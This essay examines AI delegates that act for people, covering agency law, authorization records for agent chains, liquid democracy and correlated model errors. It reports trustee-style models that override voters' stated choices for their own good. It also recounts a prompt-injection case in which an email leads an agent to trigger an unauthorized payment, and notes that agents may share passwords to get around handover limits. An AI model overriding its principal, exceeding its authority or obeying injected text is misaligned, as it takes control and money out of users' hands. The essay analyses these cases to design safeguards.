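For Republicans, switching to a trustee changed at least 43 votes in every 100. Fulay and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off: trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree but are more biased where experts don't. The evidence that trustees make better-informed decisions is weaker than it looks, because the models' default positions matched the expert consensus on every topic that had one. The trustees may have weighed the voters' interests well, or they may just have moved toward those default positions.

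The voters were also invented, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. In this study, larger models generally showed a bigger gap between the two roles than smaller ones, so greater capability doesn't obviously solve the problem.

The law of agency combines parts of both roles. The American Law Institute lists a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit, but also a duty to stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions. A human agent may therefore use judgment about how to carry out a task but may not replace it with a better one. Even if Leila's delegate correctly calculated that $200 would do her more good in a retirement account than at the food bank, it would have no right to redirect the money.

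Some people may want a trustee for certain decisions, just as they let a financial adviser manage their investments. Fulay and colleagues think any shift toward this role should be explicit to users. It should also require separate permission, because a person who asked for a delegate that votes as they would has not agreed to one that overrules them for their own good.

### What behavior can add to a mandate

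An AI delegate may use a principal's past behavior to decide how to carry out the principal's instructions, but not to create or widen its own authority. A builder can test whether an act is authorized by asking whether the instructions would cover that kind of act without the inferred preference. If Leila says "Pay my bills," the delegate may pay her phone bill and learn from her record which account she normally uses. The instruction doesn't authorize a donation to the food bank, because only her history of giving would suggest that it does.

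Some cases will be unclear. If Leila had signed a pledge and the food bank sent her an invoice, she might well think of it as a bill. When the instruction could reasonably be read either way, the delegate should ask, and it can ask about the whole category at once. It might write, "You've given the food bank $200 every December. Should I send it this year, every year, or leave it to you?"

This rule is stricter than the law of agency, which lets an agent gain authority when the principal knowingly goes along with similar acts. The strictness makes sense for software because a delegate can make hundreds of small payments that its principal barely notices, and people often approve requests without reading them. Asking is also easier for a delegate, which can send one message and record the answer, than for a human assistant, who might find it awkward to keep asking the boss for permission.

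Under this rule, if Leila is traveling and doesn't see the message until January, the food bank gets its money late and she may lose a tax deduction for that year. She can avoid this by giving a broader mandate in advance, such as "If I forget a payment I make every year, make it for me, up to $250." Her past behavior would then determine which payments the delegate makes, but the authority to make them would come from her instruction, which she can withdraw.

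## Passing authority along a delegation chain

Hana's washing machine has stopped draining. She tells her AI delegate to have it repaired for no more than $300. The delegate hands the job to a repair company's agent, which finds that the pump has failed and asks a parts dealer's agent for a replacement. The dealer has a new pump and a used one, and its agent picks the used one.

Hana gave permission to one agent, but an agent she has never heard of chose what goes into her machine. She never said whether she would accept used parts, and the dealer's agent has only the information about her that the other two agents passed on. The purchase may still look authorized because the price is within her limit.

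### When an agent may appoint another

In agency law, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of what the agent agreed to do for the principal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. Apparent authority exists when the principal has led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. The agent stays responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

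California law is more specific. Unless the principal has forbidden it, *Civil Code section 2349* lets an agent delegate in four cases "and in no others": when the act is purely mechanical, when the agent can't perform it and the subagent lawfully can, when local custom allows the delegation, or when the principal has specially authorized it. California Probate Code's *Section 4205* (2022) likewise lets someone who holds a power of attorney delegate mechanical acts, while remaining responsible for them.

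Choosing between a new pump and a used one is not a mechanical task like typing Hana's address into a booking form. Her delegate has to hire someone to fit the pump because it can't do that itself, but it could have compared the two pumps or asked her. The exception for custom is worrying for software, because companies could route tasks through one another's agents until the practice became customary, before most of their customers had heard of it.

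If an agent appoints a subagent without authority, the California Civil Code (2005) treats the agent as the subagent's principal, and the original principal has no connection with the subagent. These rules apply to AI delegates only by analogy, but the reason for them is the same. Hana chose who would use judgment on her behalf, and her delegate can't remake that choice for her just because it's convenient.

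### Recording who authorized what

A program usually proves that it has permission by presenting a token, a piece of data that another program can check. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) is a widely used standard that lets a program swap a token it has received for a new one to present to the next service. The new token can list the programs that acted earlier, but the standard has no common rules for building, preserving or checking that list over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap and proposes rules to fill it, including a version in which each program signs its own step.

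*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong without a reliable list. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read. The finance agent pays with a valid credential, although the user never authorized a payment.

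*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Suppose a nightclub admits anyone who knows a member's secret code, and a member tells it to a friend. Using the code, the friend impersonates the member. The club can't tell which of them came in, and the member can't shut the friend out without changing the code. With delegation, the friend would have a separate permission, no broader than the member's, that the club could recognize and the member could cancel.

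Permissions of this kind also let people trace responsibility one link at a time. If the dealer misuses Hana's payment details, she can complain to the company behind her delegate, which can turn to the repair company, which can turn to the dealer. None of them needs to know everyone in the chain. Bucci and colleagues stress that the responsible party has to be a person or a company, since an agent may exist for only a few seconds and nobody can punish it.

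Several recent proposals would create the necessary records. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a protocol that uses a token containing the person's identity, the task in ordinary words, an expiry time and, optionally, a maximum number of handovers. Each handover adds an entry whose signature covers all the earlier entries, so the signature check fails if anyone alters or removes one of them. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that both sides sign each handover. Then a thief who stole the repair company's signing key could not pretend that Hana's delegate had hired the company.

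Other schemes restrict what each agent can do. In *AIP* (2026), each handover can narrow the permission. *AIP* reports that its simplest tokens take less than a fifth of a millisecond to check and that each handover in a longer chain adds under 400 bytes, so speed and size are weak reasons for leaving the record out. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's payment protocol for agents, which ties the user's signed permission to the contents of a particular transaction. It also proposes reserving money against an overall limit before any agent can spend it. This would help when a task branches, because two agents that each know only about Hana's $300 limit could spend $600 between them.

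None of these records can show that Hana would have accepted a used pump. Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol doesn't check whether an action fits what the person meant, and that a deceived agent could sign a genuine entry with a misleading description. The record would show that the dealer's permission came from Hana, but the account of her wishes could still have changed as it passed down the chain.

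### How a preference gets lost

Suppose each agent passes on only its own conclusion about whether Hana would accept used parts, and the next agent may misread it. Let *q* be the probability that a handover preserves a yes-or-no choice, and let *A*ₖ be the probability that the choice still agrees with Hana's after *k* handovers. The choice will agree after one more handover if it was right and the agent preserves it, or if it was wrong and the agent accidentally reverses it:

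*A*ₖ₊₁ = *qA*ₖ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *A*ₖ)

Since the choice starts out as Hana's own, *A*₀ = 1, and the result is:

*A*ₖ = (1 + (2*q* − 1)ᵏ)/2

For illustration, let *q* be 0.74, the match rate of the agent that learned from past choices in *Should I State or Should I Show?* The choice then agrees with Hana's 74% of the time after one handover, 61.5% after two and 55.5% after three. Some of this agreement is luck. After two handovers, both agents have preserved the choice in 54.8% of cases, and in another 6.8% the second agent's error has cancelled the first's.

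After three handovers, the dealer's agent therefore does little better than tossing a coin. It might do better by ignoring what it received, since an agent in the lottery experiment that knew nothing about a participant still matched 65% of their choices. If handovers were this unreliable, two would be enough to make Hana's supposed preference a worse guide than a guess about people in general.

Better agents delay the problem. With *q* = 0.95, agreement is still 86% after three handovers, but it falls to 67% after ten.

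The formula assumes that there are only two options, every handover is equally reliable, a yes and a no are equally likely to be passed on correctly, and errors are independent. It also assumes that each agent relies entirely on the previous agent's answer. The value of 0.74 comes from a single agent predicting choices between lotteries, not from agents passing messages to one another. If Hana had written "no used parts", an agent would only have to copy the words, and *q* should be close to 1.

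Results can be worse than the formula implies if errors tend to go in one direction. Suppose the agents always preserve a yes but turn a no into a yes 26% of the time, perhaps because their makers earn more from used parts. Once Hana's refusal has been changed, no later error can restore it, so the chance that it survives three handovers is 0.74³, or about 41%. Choices among many options deteriorate in much the same way, because a second error is unlikely to restore the original choice.

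Errors that aren't independent can make results better or worse. Agents that run on the same model may all interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way. Later agents may then add few new errors, but they are also unlikely to correct the first one.

A builder has most control over the assumption that each agent relies on the previous agent's answer. If the dealer's agent received Hana's own words and the evidence about her preferences, its inference would be only one step removed from her, however many agents had forwarded the message. Agreement could then stay near 74% instead of falling to 55.5%. But the dealer would learn about Hana's past purchases. It would be more private to forward only her instruction and let the other agents ask her delegate about her preferences.

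### Delegations that voters can suspend

A vote, unlike an errand, doesn't change as it is passed along, but its owner may know less and less about the person who finally casts it. In the playground example, Ana delegates her vote to Ben, who delegates both votes to Chloe. Many models of liquid democracy treat these delegations as fixed. In LiquidFeedback, the software that Germany's Pirate Party used, they apply only if the delegator doesn't vote directly. If Ben votes on the playground himself, the software suspends his delegation to Chloe for that decision, and he casts Ana's vote along with his own.

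*Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of influence for delegations that people can suspend in this way. It assumes that each voter delegates with probability *p* and otherwise votes directly. A proxy's expected weight is the average number of votes the proxy casts when voting directly, including their own.

If Ana and Ben both delegate directly to Chloe, each of their votes reaches her with probability *p*, so her expected weight is 1 + 2*p*. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben to Chloe, Ben's vote still reaches Chloe with probability *p*. Ana's vote reaches Chloe only if neither Ana nor Ben votes directly, which has probability *p*², so Chloe's expected weight is 1 + *p* + *p*². When *p* is 0.5, her expected weight is 2 in the direct arrangement and 1.75 in the chain, although the usual count gives her 3 in both.

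A chain of *l* links adds

*p* + *p*² + … + *pˡ* = *p*(1 − *pˡ*)/(1 − *p*)

votes to the weight of the proxy at its end. The table shows how many votes a proxy can expect to gain from different arrangements.

| Probability that each voter delegates | Ten voters in a chain | Ten voters delegating directly | A chain of unlimited length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 19 |
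| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 99 |

When people vote directly half the time, even an endless chain of delegation gives the final proxy only one extra vote on average, because someone along the way nearly always votes directly. Grossi and colleagues conclude that letting people pass on the votes they receive can limit a proxy's power, although critics of liquid democracy have often blamed this practice for increasing it.

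Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, illustrate the difference with 10,000 delegations. If each delegator has an even chance of voting directly, a proxy at the end of a single chain can expect to cast about two votes, while one who receives all the delegations directly can expect to cast 5,001. They warn that restricting chains could backfire, because people who can't rely on a neighbor to pass their vote on may give it straight to a well-known figure, whose weight would then grow without the reduction that chains produce.

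Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that real voters differ in how likely they are to vote, which can matter a good deal in a particular chain. Ana's vote never reaches Chloe if Ben always votes, and Ben provides no damping if he never votes. People are also more likely to vote when the stakes are high, which should strengthen the damping when it is most needed.

### What changes when delegates are always on

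The damping depends on people often voting for themselves. Grossi and colleagues don't discuss AI delegates, so the following is an inference from their formula. Always-on AI delegates would probably push *p* toward 1 and remove most of the damping. People suspend a delegation when they hear about a decision and care enough to vote on it, and a delegate that quietly handles every decision gives them fewer occasions to do so.

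Ten links are worth about one vote when *p* is 0.5 and 7.6 votes when *p* is 0.95. At 0.95, a long chain gives a proxy almost as much weight as direct delegations would, so the argument that chains limit power is much weaker.

Votes would also end up further from their owners. Ana's vote has a 12.5% chance of traveling at least three links along a longer chain when *p* is 0.5, and an 86% chance when it is 0.95. Suppose each person in the chain agrees with the next on 74% of yes-or-no questions, and the disagreements are independent. The fidelity formula then applies to proxies too, and someone three links away would agree with Ana on only 55.5% of the questions. This matters less when few votes travel that far. In practice, people may choose like-minded proxies, which would raise agreement, but Ana has no say in whom Ben chooses.

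Nobody seems to have measured how AI delegates affect *p*, and a well-designed delegate could reduce it. Ana's delegate might tell her on Wednesday that the playground vote is on Friday and that her vote is set to go to Chloe, who supports the plan. Ana may then decide to vote herself. If the delegate instead cast her ballot without a proxy, there would be no chain of voters, but the same AI model might be casting ballots for many other people.

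### Cycles and penalties for long chains

If Chloe names Ana as her own fallback, the three of them form a cycle. In models where people either delegate or vote, a cycle wastes all their votes. If they can suspend their delegations, any one of them can vote on behalf of the others, and the votes go unused only when none of the three votes.

*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) shows that sensible voters have reason to form delegation cycles. In its model, people want a representative whose views are close to theirs but don't know who will turn out to vote. An arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing their own delegation. If acceptance is always mutual and nobody is certain to vote or to stay away, every connected group of two or more voters in an equilibrium contains exactly one cycle.

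This defense of cycles also weakens as *p* rises. The chance that nobody in a three-person cycle votes is *p*³, which is 12.5% when *p* is 0.5 but 86% when it is 0.95. A similar problem could arise with errands if three agents kept passing Hana's repair to one another and none booked it. A limit on handovers would stop this, and so would a record that let an agent recognize a task it had already passed on.

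Another way to restrain long chains is to reduce a vote's weight each time someone passes it on. In *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation*, Bersetche (2022) proposes a system in which a vote loses a fraction *ε* of its remaining weight at each link, so after *k* links it has lost 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ of its original weight. A 5% penalty removes about 40% over ten links. Bersetche proves that any positive penalty guarantees an equilibrium, whereas the standard model of liquid democracy may have none. In Brill and colleagues' model, limiting each chain to two voters has the same effect.

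Stability is useful because people can otherwise keep changing their delegations in response to one another. But a penalty destroys part of Ana's vote, whereas suspension only means that Ben casts it instead of Chloe. The penalty also disadvantages people who trust a neighbor compared with those who delegate directly to someone prominent, which would encourage the direct delegations that worry Grossi and Nitsche.

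### Keeping the chain under the principal's control

An AI delegate should keep delegation chains short, record them, and let the principal interrupt them at any link. For errands, the number of times agents hand on a decision matters more than the number of agents involved. Hana's delegate can let other agents look up prices, check stock and book a technician. Any choice that depends on her preferences, such as whether to accept a used pump, should come back to her delegate, or to her if the delegate isn't sure. Her preference then passes through only one agent, even if five others help find the part.

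A complete ban on further handovers would be simpler but might not work. Bucci and colleagues warn that an agent that can't pass on a permission may share its password or relay another agent's requests as its own. Both make it harder to find out who did what. A limit that an agent can ask Hana to extend is less likely to encourage these workarounds.

The record should include Hana's original words and show which agent received which permission. It should also mark inferred preferences as inferred at every handover. Otherwise, a guess that she accepts used parts could reach the dealer as if it were her instruction.

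Canceling authority along a chain is harder than recording it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends by revocation only when the agent has notice of it. If Hana cancels the repair and only her own delegate finds out, the dealer may still ship the pump. Dalugoda's protocol has no central list of canceled permissions, and its tokens last 24 hours by default, so the dealer's agent could accept one that Hana had canceled an hour earlier. A competing protocol requires agents to check a central registry before every action, which would catch the cancellation but makes everyone dependent on the registry. For a repair like Hana's, the builder could use tokens that expire within minutes and have the dealer's agent check with her delegate before charging her.

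Hana doesn't need a message about every handover. Surapani and colleagues would require new human approval only for high-risk actions, such as payments and deletions. Her delegate could ask her once, before anyone orders the part: "The repair company can fit a used pump for $190 or a new one for $260. You've bought used appliances before, but I don't know if you'd want a used part. Which should I choose?"

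Ana also needs control over whether Ben can pass her vote on. She can already vote directly or take her vote back from him, but she may trust Ben and not Chloe. The system should let her delegate to Ben "and no further", and should tell her before Friday if he is about to pass her vote on. If he doesn't vote and she doesn't respond, nobody will cast her vote, but she may prefer that to having Chloe cast it.

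## Limiting how much weight one delegate or model carries

Ana can stop her vote from reaching Chloe, but she can't control how many other people's votes Chloe receives. If a thousand neighbors each decide, for good reasons, that Chloe should represent them, she can settle the playground question alone, even though none of them meant to give her that power.

Something similar happened in Germany's Pirate Party, whose voting software had more than 10,000 active users at its peak. Most members received no delegations, while a few "super-voters" collected enormous weight. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) quotes a *Der Spiegel* report that one super-voter's "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office. It also cites a study of the party's daily records from 2010 to 2013, in which Christoph Kling and colleagues found that super-voters often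 sided with the majority and did not fully use their power to change results. Even so, members questioned whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

### When delegating to better-informed voters backfires

Concentrated weight can also worsen decisions, even when everyone chooses a well-informed proxy. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) study votes on questions with one correct answer, such as whether the soil at the playground site is contaminated. A voter's competence is their probability of voting for the correct answer. Kahng and colleagues generously assume that people delegate only to someone they know whose competence exceeds their own by more than a fixed margin.

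In the main example, everyone knows one expert, who is right with probability 4/5. Everyone else is right with probability 2/3. If they all delegate to the expert, the network is a star with the expert at the center, and the expert decides alone.

| Number of voters | Chance of a correct result if everyone votes | Chance if everyone delegates to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 11 | 90% | 80% |
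| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Direct voting becomes more accurate as more people vote because independent errors tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. By delegating, each person in the star replaces a vote that has a 67% chance of being right with one that has an 80% chance, but all the votes are now right or wrong together.

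A cautious rule for delegating might seem to avoid this, so Kahng and colleagues ask whether any rule could. They define the gain of a delegation mechanism *M* on a network *G* as

gain(*M*, *G*) = *P*ₘ(*G*) − *P*ᴅ(*G*),

where *P*ₘ is the probability of a correct result under the mechanism and *P*ᴅ the probability under direct voting. A mechanism has "positive gain" if there is some fixed amount γ > 0 such that, for every large enough number of voters, it gains at least γ on at least one network. It does "no harm" if its worst possible loss shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows. Direct voting does no harm but never gains anything.

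A mechanism is local if each voter's decision depends only on whom they know and which of those people are sufficiently more competent than they are. This describes liquid democracy as people usually imagine it, with nobody coordinating the delegations. Kahng and colleagues prove that no local mechanism can have both properties.

Any mechanism with positive gain must sometimes let people delegate, so there must be some situation, such as knowing ten people of whom three are more competent, in which a voter delegates with a fixed probability. Kahng and colleagues construct a network where a great many voters are in that situation and all know the same three experts. They add unconnected voters who are competent enough that direct voting would almost certainly succeed, but by a margin small enough that the delegated votes can change the result. If all three experts are wrong, the result is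 wrong too, and the chance of that does not shrink as more voters join. No individual voter can tell this network from one where delegating helps.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that disaster will happen. If the three experts were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only 0.8% of votes.

### Caps, and conditions that make delegation safe

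To avoid this result, someone has to see the whole network. Kahng and colleagues describe a central mechanism that finds the voter whom the most people would accept as a proxy and assigns that voter delegations up to a cap. It then removes that voter and their delegators and repeats the process.

They prove that this mechanism has positive gain and does no harm if no voter's competence is too close to 0 or 1 and the cap grows with the number of voters *n*, but more slowly than √(log *n*). For a million voters, √(log *n*) is only 3.7. The theorem applies as *n* grows without limit, so it doesn't prescribe a cap for any particular town, but the proof clearly requires a tight one.

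The condition on competence is needed because a single delegation can affect the result when everyone else's vote is predictable. Suppose all but two votes are certain, and the result is correct if at least one of the two remaining voters is right. Their competences are 1/3 and 2/3. If both vote, the chance of a correct result is 7/9, but if the weaker voter delegates to the stronger, it falls to 2/3.

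*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary delegation is safer than the theorem suggests. In its model, people can delegate to anyone, not just to those they know, and choose partly at random. The paper shows that delegation does no harm if it meets two conditions with high probability. The largest weight any delegate carries, as a share of the electorate, must shrink toward zero as the electorate grows, and delegation must raise the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed fraction of the electorate.

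Three kinds of behavior provably meet these conditions. In the first, people delegate with a fixed probability to a random voter more competent than themselves. In the second, they delegate to anyone at random, with less competent people delegating more often. In the third, they delegate with a fixed probability and favor more competent voters, but don't always choose them. In the last two cases, the largest weight any one voter carries grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of voters.

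The results depend on enough people continuing to vote for themselves. In the first case, the proof requires the probability of delegating to be below 1, and always-on AI delegates could bring it close to 1. Election organizers can monitor the largest weight, but they can check whether delegation has raised competence only if they later learn the correct answers.

### A critique and a reply

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, doubt that people would delegate to better-informed voters. Someone with a competence of 10% is usually confident of the wrong answer, so they will see a person with a competence of 70% as badly misinformed. They may prefer a proxy who shares their error and seems more expert. If people delegate this way, any local mechanism can do almost 50 percentage points worse than having everyone vote or having everyone who can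 delegate do so, whichever is better.

Caragiannis and Micha also show that delegating to a less competent voter can help. Suppose 100 of 201 voters are always wrong. The other 101 are a proxy who is right 98% of the time and 100 followers who are each right 99% of the time. If everyone votes independently, the majority is right only when all 101 are right, which has a 36% chance. If the followers delegate to the proxy, the majority has a 98% chance of being right. Delegation helps here because it makes the 101 votes right or wrong together, whereas a single error among independent votes would lose the election.

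Their last objection is that the best set of delegations is computationally hard to find or approximate, even with complete information. They therefore question whether voters acting separately can be expected to find it.

Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that people choose proxies mainly on trust and reputation. A student who has the wrong answer to a math question may still delegate to a professor who disagrees with them. Voters also make most delegations before they have any opinion on the particular question. In the Pirate Party's figures for January 2014, delegated votes had risen to about 80% of the total, while only about 10% of registered users were still active.

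Butterworth and Booth estimate that the critics' account of delegation is irrelevant to about 99% of delegations. That figure comes from extrapolation and guesswork, since the party's data do not show which delegations people made in advance. Their general point about trust is more persuasive, but trust tracks competence only if people can eventually find out who was right. They also think networks like the one with 201 voters are unlikely in practice, and that the best set of delegations doesn't matter if a good enough one gives the correct result. Both replies rely on limits that spread voting power sensibly, so their defense also supports limiting the weight any one delegate carries.

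### Naming two possible proxies

Caps are hard to enforce, because people can copy a proxy's ballot. If Chloe has reached her limit, Ana can ask how Chloe is voting and cast the same vote. Chloe then has as much influence as she would without the cap, but the official record doesn't show it. Gölz and colleagues credit this objection to Jan Behrens and colleagues, and propose letting people name two acceptable proxies instead of setting a cap. The system works out who would finally cast the vote under each choice and picks the person with less weight.

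The comparison of the schemes uses a model in which voters join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability *d*, choosing at random among those who joined earlier. If each newcomer who delegates names one proxy, the largest weight after *t* people have joined almost certainly grows at least as fast as some power of *t*. The first voter's expected weight grows in proportion to *t*ᵈ. With 10,000 people, that voter carries an average of about 113 votes when *d* is 0.5 and about 6,400 when *d* is 0.95.

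If newcomers name two, the largest weight is almost certain to be

log₂ log *t* + a bounded amount.

The first term is 3.2 for 10,000 people and 3.8 for a million. Naming more than two proxies adds little in their simulations.

The scheme works less well if people strongly favor proxies who are already popular. In one simulation with such a strong preference, 98.8% of those delegating named the heaviest voter twice, so the system had no alternative to choose. When the preference was more moderate, naming two proxies still reduced the largest weight considerably. The scheme also respects Ana's permission, because her vote goes only where she said it could, although people further along the chain may be strangers to her.

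Ana could use the same method with AI delegates by naming two models she would accept. That would spread the votes among models, but it would make the result safer only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### People delegate too much

Delegation can improve a decision if people use it sparingly. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) prove in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that in a finite group with known experts and at least two other members, some pattern of delegation always beats having everyone vote. They then tested whether people would find such a pattern.

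In the first experiment, 300 participants each got a private hint about which of two boxes held a prize, then guessed. They knew how reliable their own hint was. Each group of five had one expert, whose hint was right 70% of the time, and four others, whose hints were right between 50% and 70% of the time. If everyone voted according to their own hint, the group would be right 71.7% of the time. If everyone delegated to the expert, it would be right 70% of the time. The group would do best, at 73.1%, if only people whose hints were right less than about 54% of the time delegated.

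About one in five non-experts should therefore have delegated. In groups of five and fifteen, participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have.

The effect on group decisions was small and not statistically significant, because the voting methods usually produced the same result. So Mooers and colleagues resampled their data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and looked at the decisions where the methods disagreed. Having everyone vote did better than delegation in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen. Letting people abstain did better than making everyone vote in most of the simulations.

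One possible explanation is that people compare their own hint with the expert's. If theirs is right 55% of the time and the expert's is right 70% of the time, handing over the vote looks like an obvious improvement. They may not consider that others will do the same and that the group will lose all their hints.

The second experiment tested whether the exact percentages had led people to make that comparison. The researchers showed 550 people a cloud of moving dots for one second and asked which way some of them were drifting. The participants didn't know exactly how accurate they or the experts were, but they still delegated much more often than they abstained. Having everyone vote did better than delegation in 87% of the simulations for groups of five, 97% for groups of fifteen and 95% for a group of 125.

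Neither experiment involved AI. But a company that advertises its delegate as better informed than its users encourages them to make the same comparison. If all of a town's residents then use the delegate, the town's decisions could leave out much of what they collectively know.

### Votes without a correct answer

The theorems and experiments all assume that one answer is correct. A question such as whether to build a playground may have no correct answer, because Ana wants somewhere for her children to play and Dev wants a quiet street. But an AI delegate can still make a mistake by voting yes for Dev. A reasonable substitute for correctness is whether the result matches the one people would have produced if they had voted themselves.

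Let *s* be the share of voters who are truly in favor, *a* the share of supporters' votes that delegates wrongly record as no, and *b* the share of opponents' votes that they wrongly record as yes. The recorded share in favor is

*r* = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Suppose 52% are in favor and delegates flip 26% of all votes at random, which is the error rate of the choice-based agent in the lottery experiment. Then

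*r* = 0.52 × 0.74 + 0.48 × 0.26 = 51.0%.

The lead has narrowed, but supporters would still very likely win if enough people vote. With 1,000 voters, they would keep their majority despite random errors about three times in four. With 10,000, they would keep it more than 98% of the time.

Now suppose the delegates understand opponents slightly better and flip only 20% of their votes. Then

*r* = 0.52 × 0.74 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 48.1%.

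The playground loses, and adding more voters only makes the wrong result more certain. The overall match rate has risen from 74% to 77%, so a company could truthfully say its delegate had become more accurate. A much smaller difference in error rates would reverse this vote, because the two sides tie when delegates flip 24% of opponents' votes and 26% of supporters'.

Builders should therefore measure errors separately for each side of a question. Uneven errors are a realistic worry, because the trustees in Fulay and colleagues' simulations shifted Republicans' votes much more than Democrats'.

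A model's bias may also change from one ballot to the next, for example with the wording. Suppose the model flips 26% of supporters' votes and 20% of opponents' on half of all ballots, and the reverse on the other half. On average, it flips 23% of the votes on each side, so it appears unbiased. But with 52% in favor, the playground would lose on the first kind of ballot and win on the second, so the recorded result would be wrong half the time. Ten thousand delegates with one vote each could make this error together if they ran on the same model, and no cap on individual proxies would detect it.

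### Different companies' models make similar mistakes

Spreading the votes over several companies' models should help if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

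Models from the same company, or with the same design, agreed more often when wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even when their companies and designs differed. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants independently, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this difference is expected, since any sensible ranking favors qualified applicants, but it shows that having many separate decision-makers may give people little protection.

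Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number of independent votes is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

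The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total to 2.6. The nine models' majority answer was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

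Using only one model from each company reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9. Human judges were more independent, and ten of them provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

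Models do not always make the same errors, however. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions, though 17 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. It also shows that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often a whole group will fail together, so a town that wants to know this has to test the group directly.

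These figures apply only partly to voting. The models were all answering the same question, while Ana's delegate has to work out what Ana wants and Dev's delegate has to work out what Dev wants. Some of the delegates' errors will come from gaps in each person's record and should be largely independent. But every delegate also has to interpret the same ballot and decide what to do when a person's record contains nothing about playgrounds. Similar models could tilt many votes in the same direction on these shared questions.

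### When news arrives after people delegate

People usually choose a delegate before they know what will happen during the campaign. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when everyone then receives a public signal, such as an audit or a misleading report, that makes some voters more reliable and others less so. It proves that delegating to people with higher average competence can do harm, and delegating to people with lower average competence can help.

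Suppose a report on the playground soil is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Of 1,000 residents, 900 will ignore it and each be right 60% of the time in either case. The other 100 will read it and each be right 90% of the time if it is accurate but only 40% if it is misleading, for an average of 65%. If everyone votes, the majority is almost certain to be right in either case. If the 900 instead divide their votes evenly among the 100 because the readers have a higher average, the majority will almost always be right if the report is accurate and almost always wrong if it is misleading.

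Delegation has thus reduced near certainty to about 50%, even though no proxy has more than ten votes. The cap doesn't prevent this because all the proxies rely on the same report.

A web page that thousands of delegates consult could mislead a model in the same way, and an update to the model after people have signed up could have a similar effect. Gilbert and colleagues suggest delegating only to someone who is better by a set margin whatever the signal is. A similar test for an AI delegate would measure its accuracy under several kinds of news, including false reports, and use the worst result instead of the average. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious rule may permit very little delegation when different people are better in different circumstances.

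### Voting rules that absorb errors

Some ways of counting votes are less sensitive to delegates' mistakes. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used language models to imitate voters in real elections, including a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau. In Aarau, 1,703 residents divided 50,000 francs among local projects chosen from a list of 33 (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*).

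A common rule for such votes funds the most popular project, then the next most popular one the city can still afford, until the money runs out. Aarau used a proportional rule called the method of equal shares. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget, about 29 francs in Aarau, which can go only toward projects that voter supported. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it together, so a 3,000-franc project needs just over 100 supporters who still have their full share.

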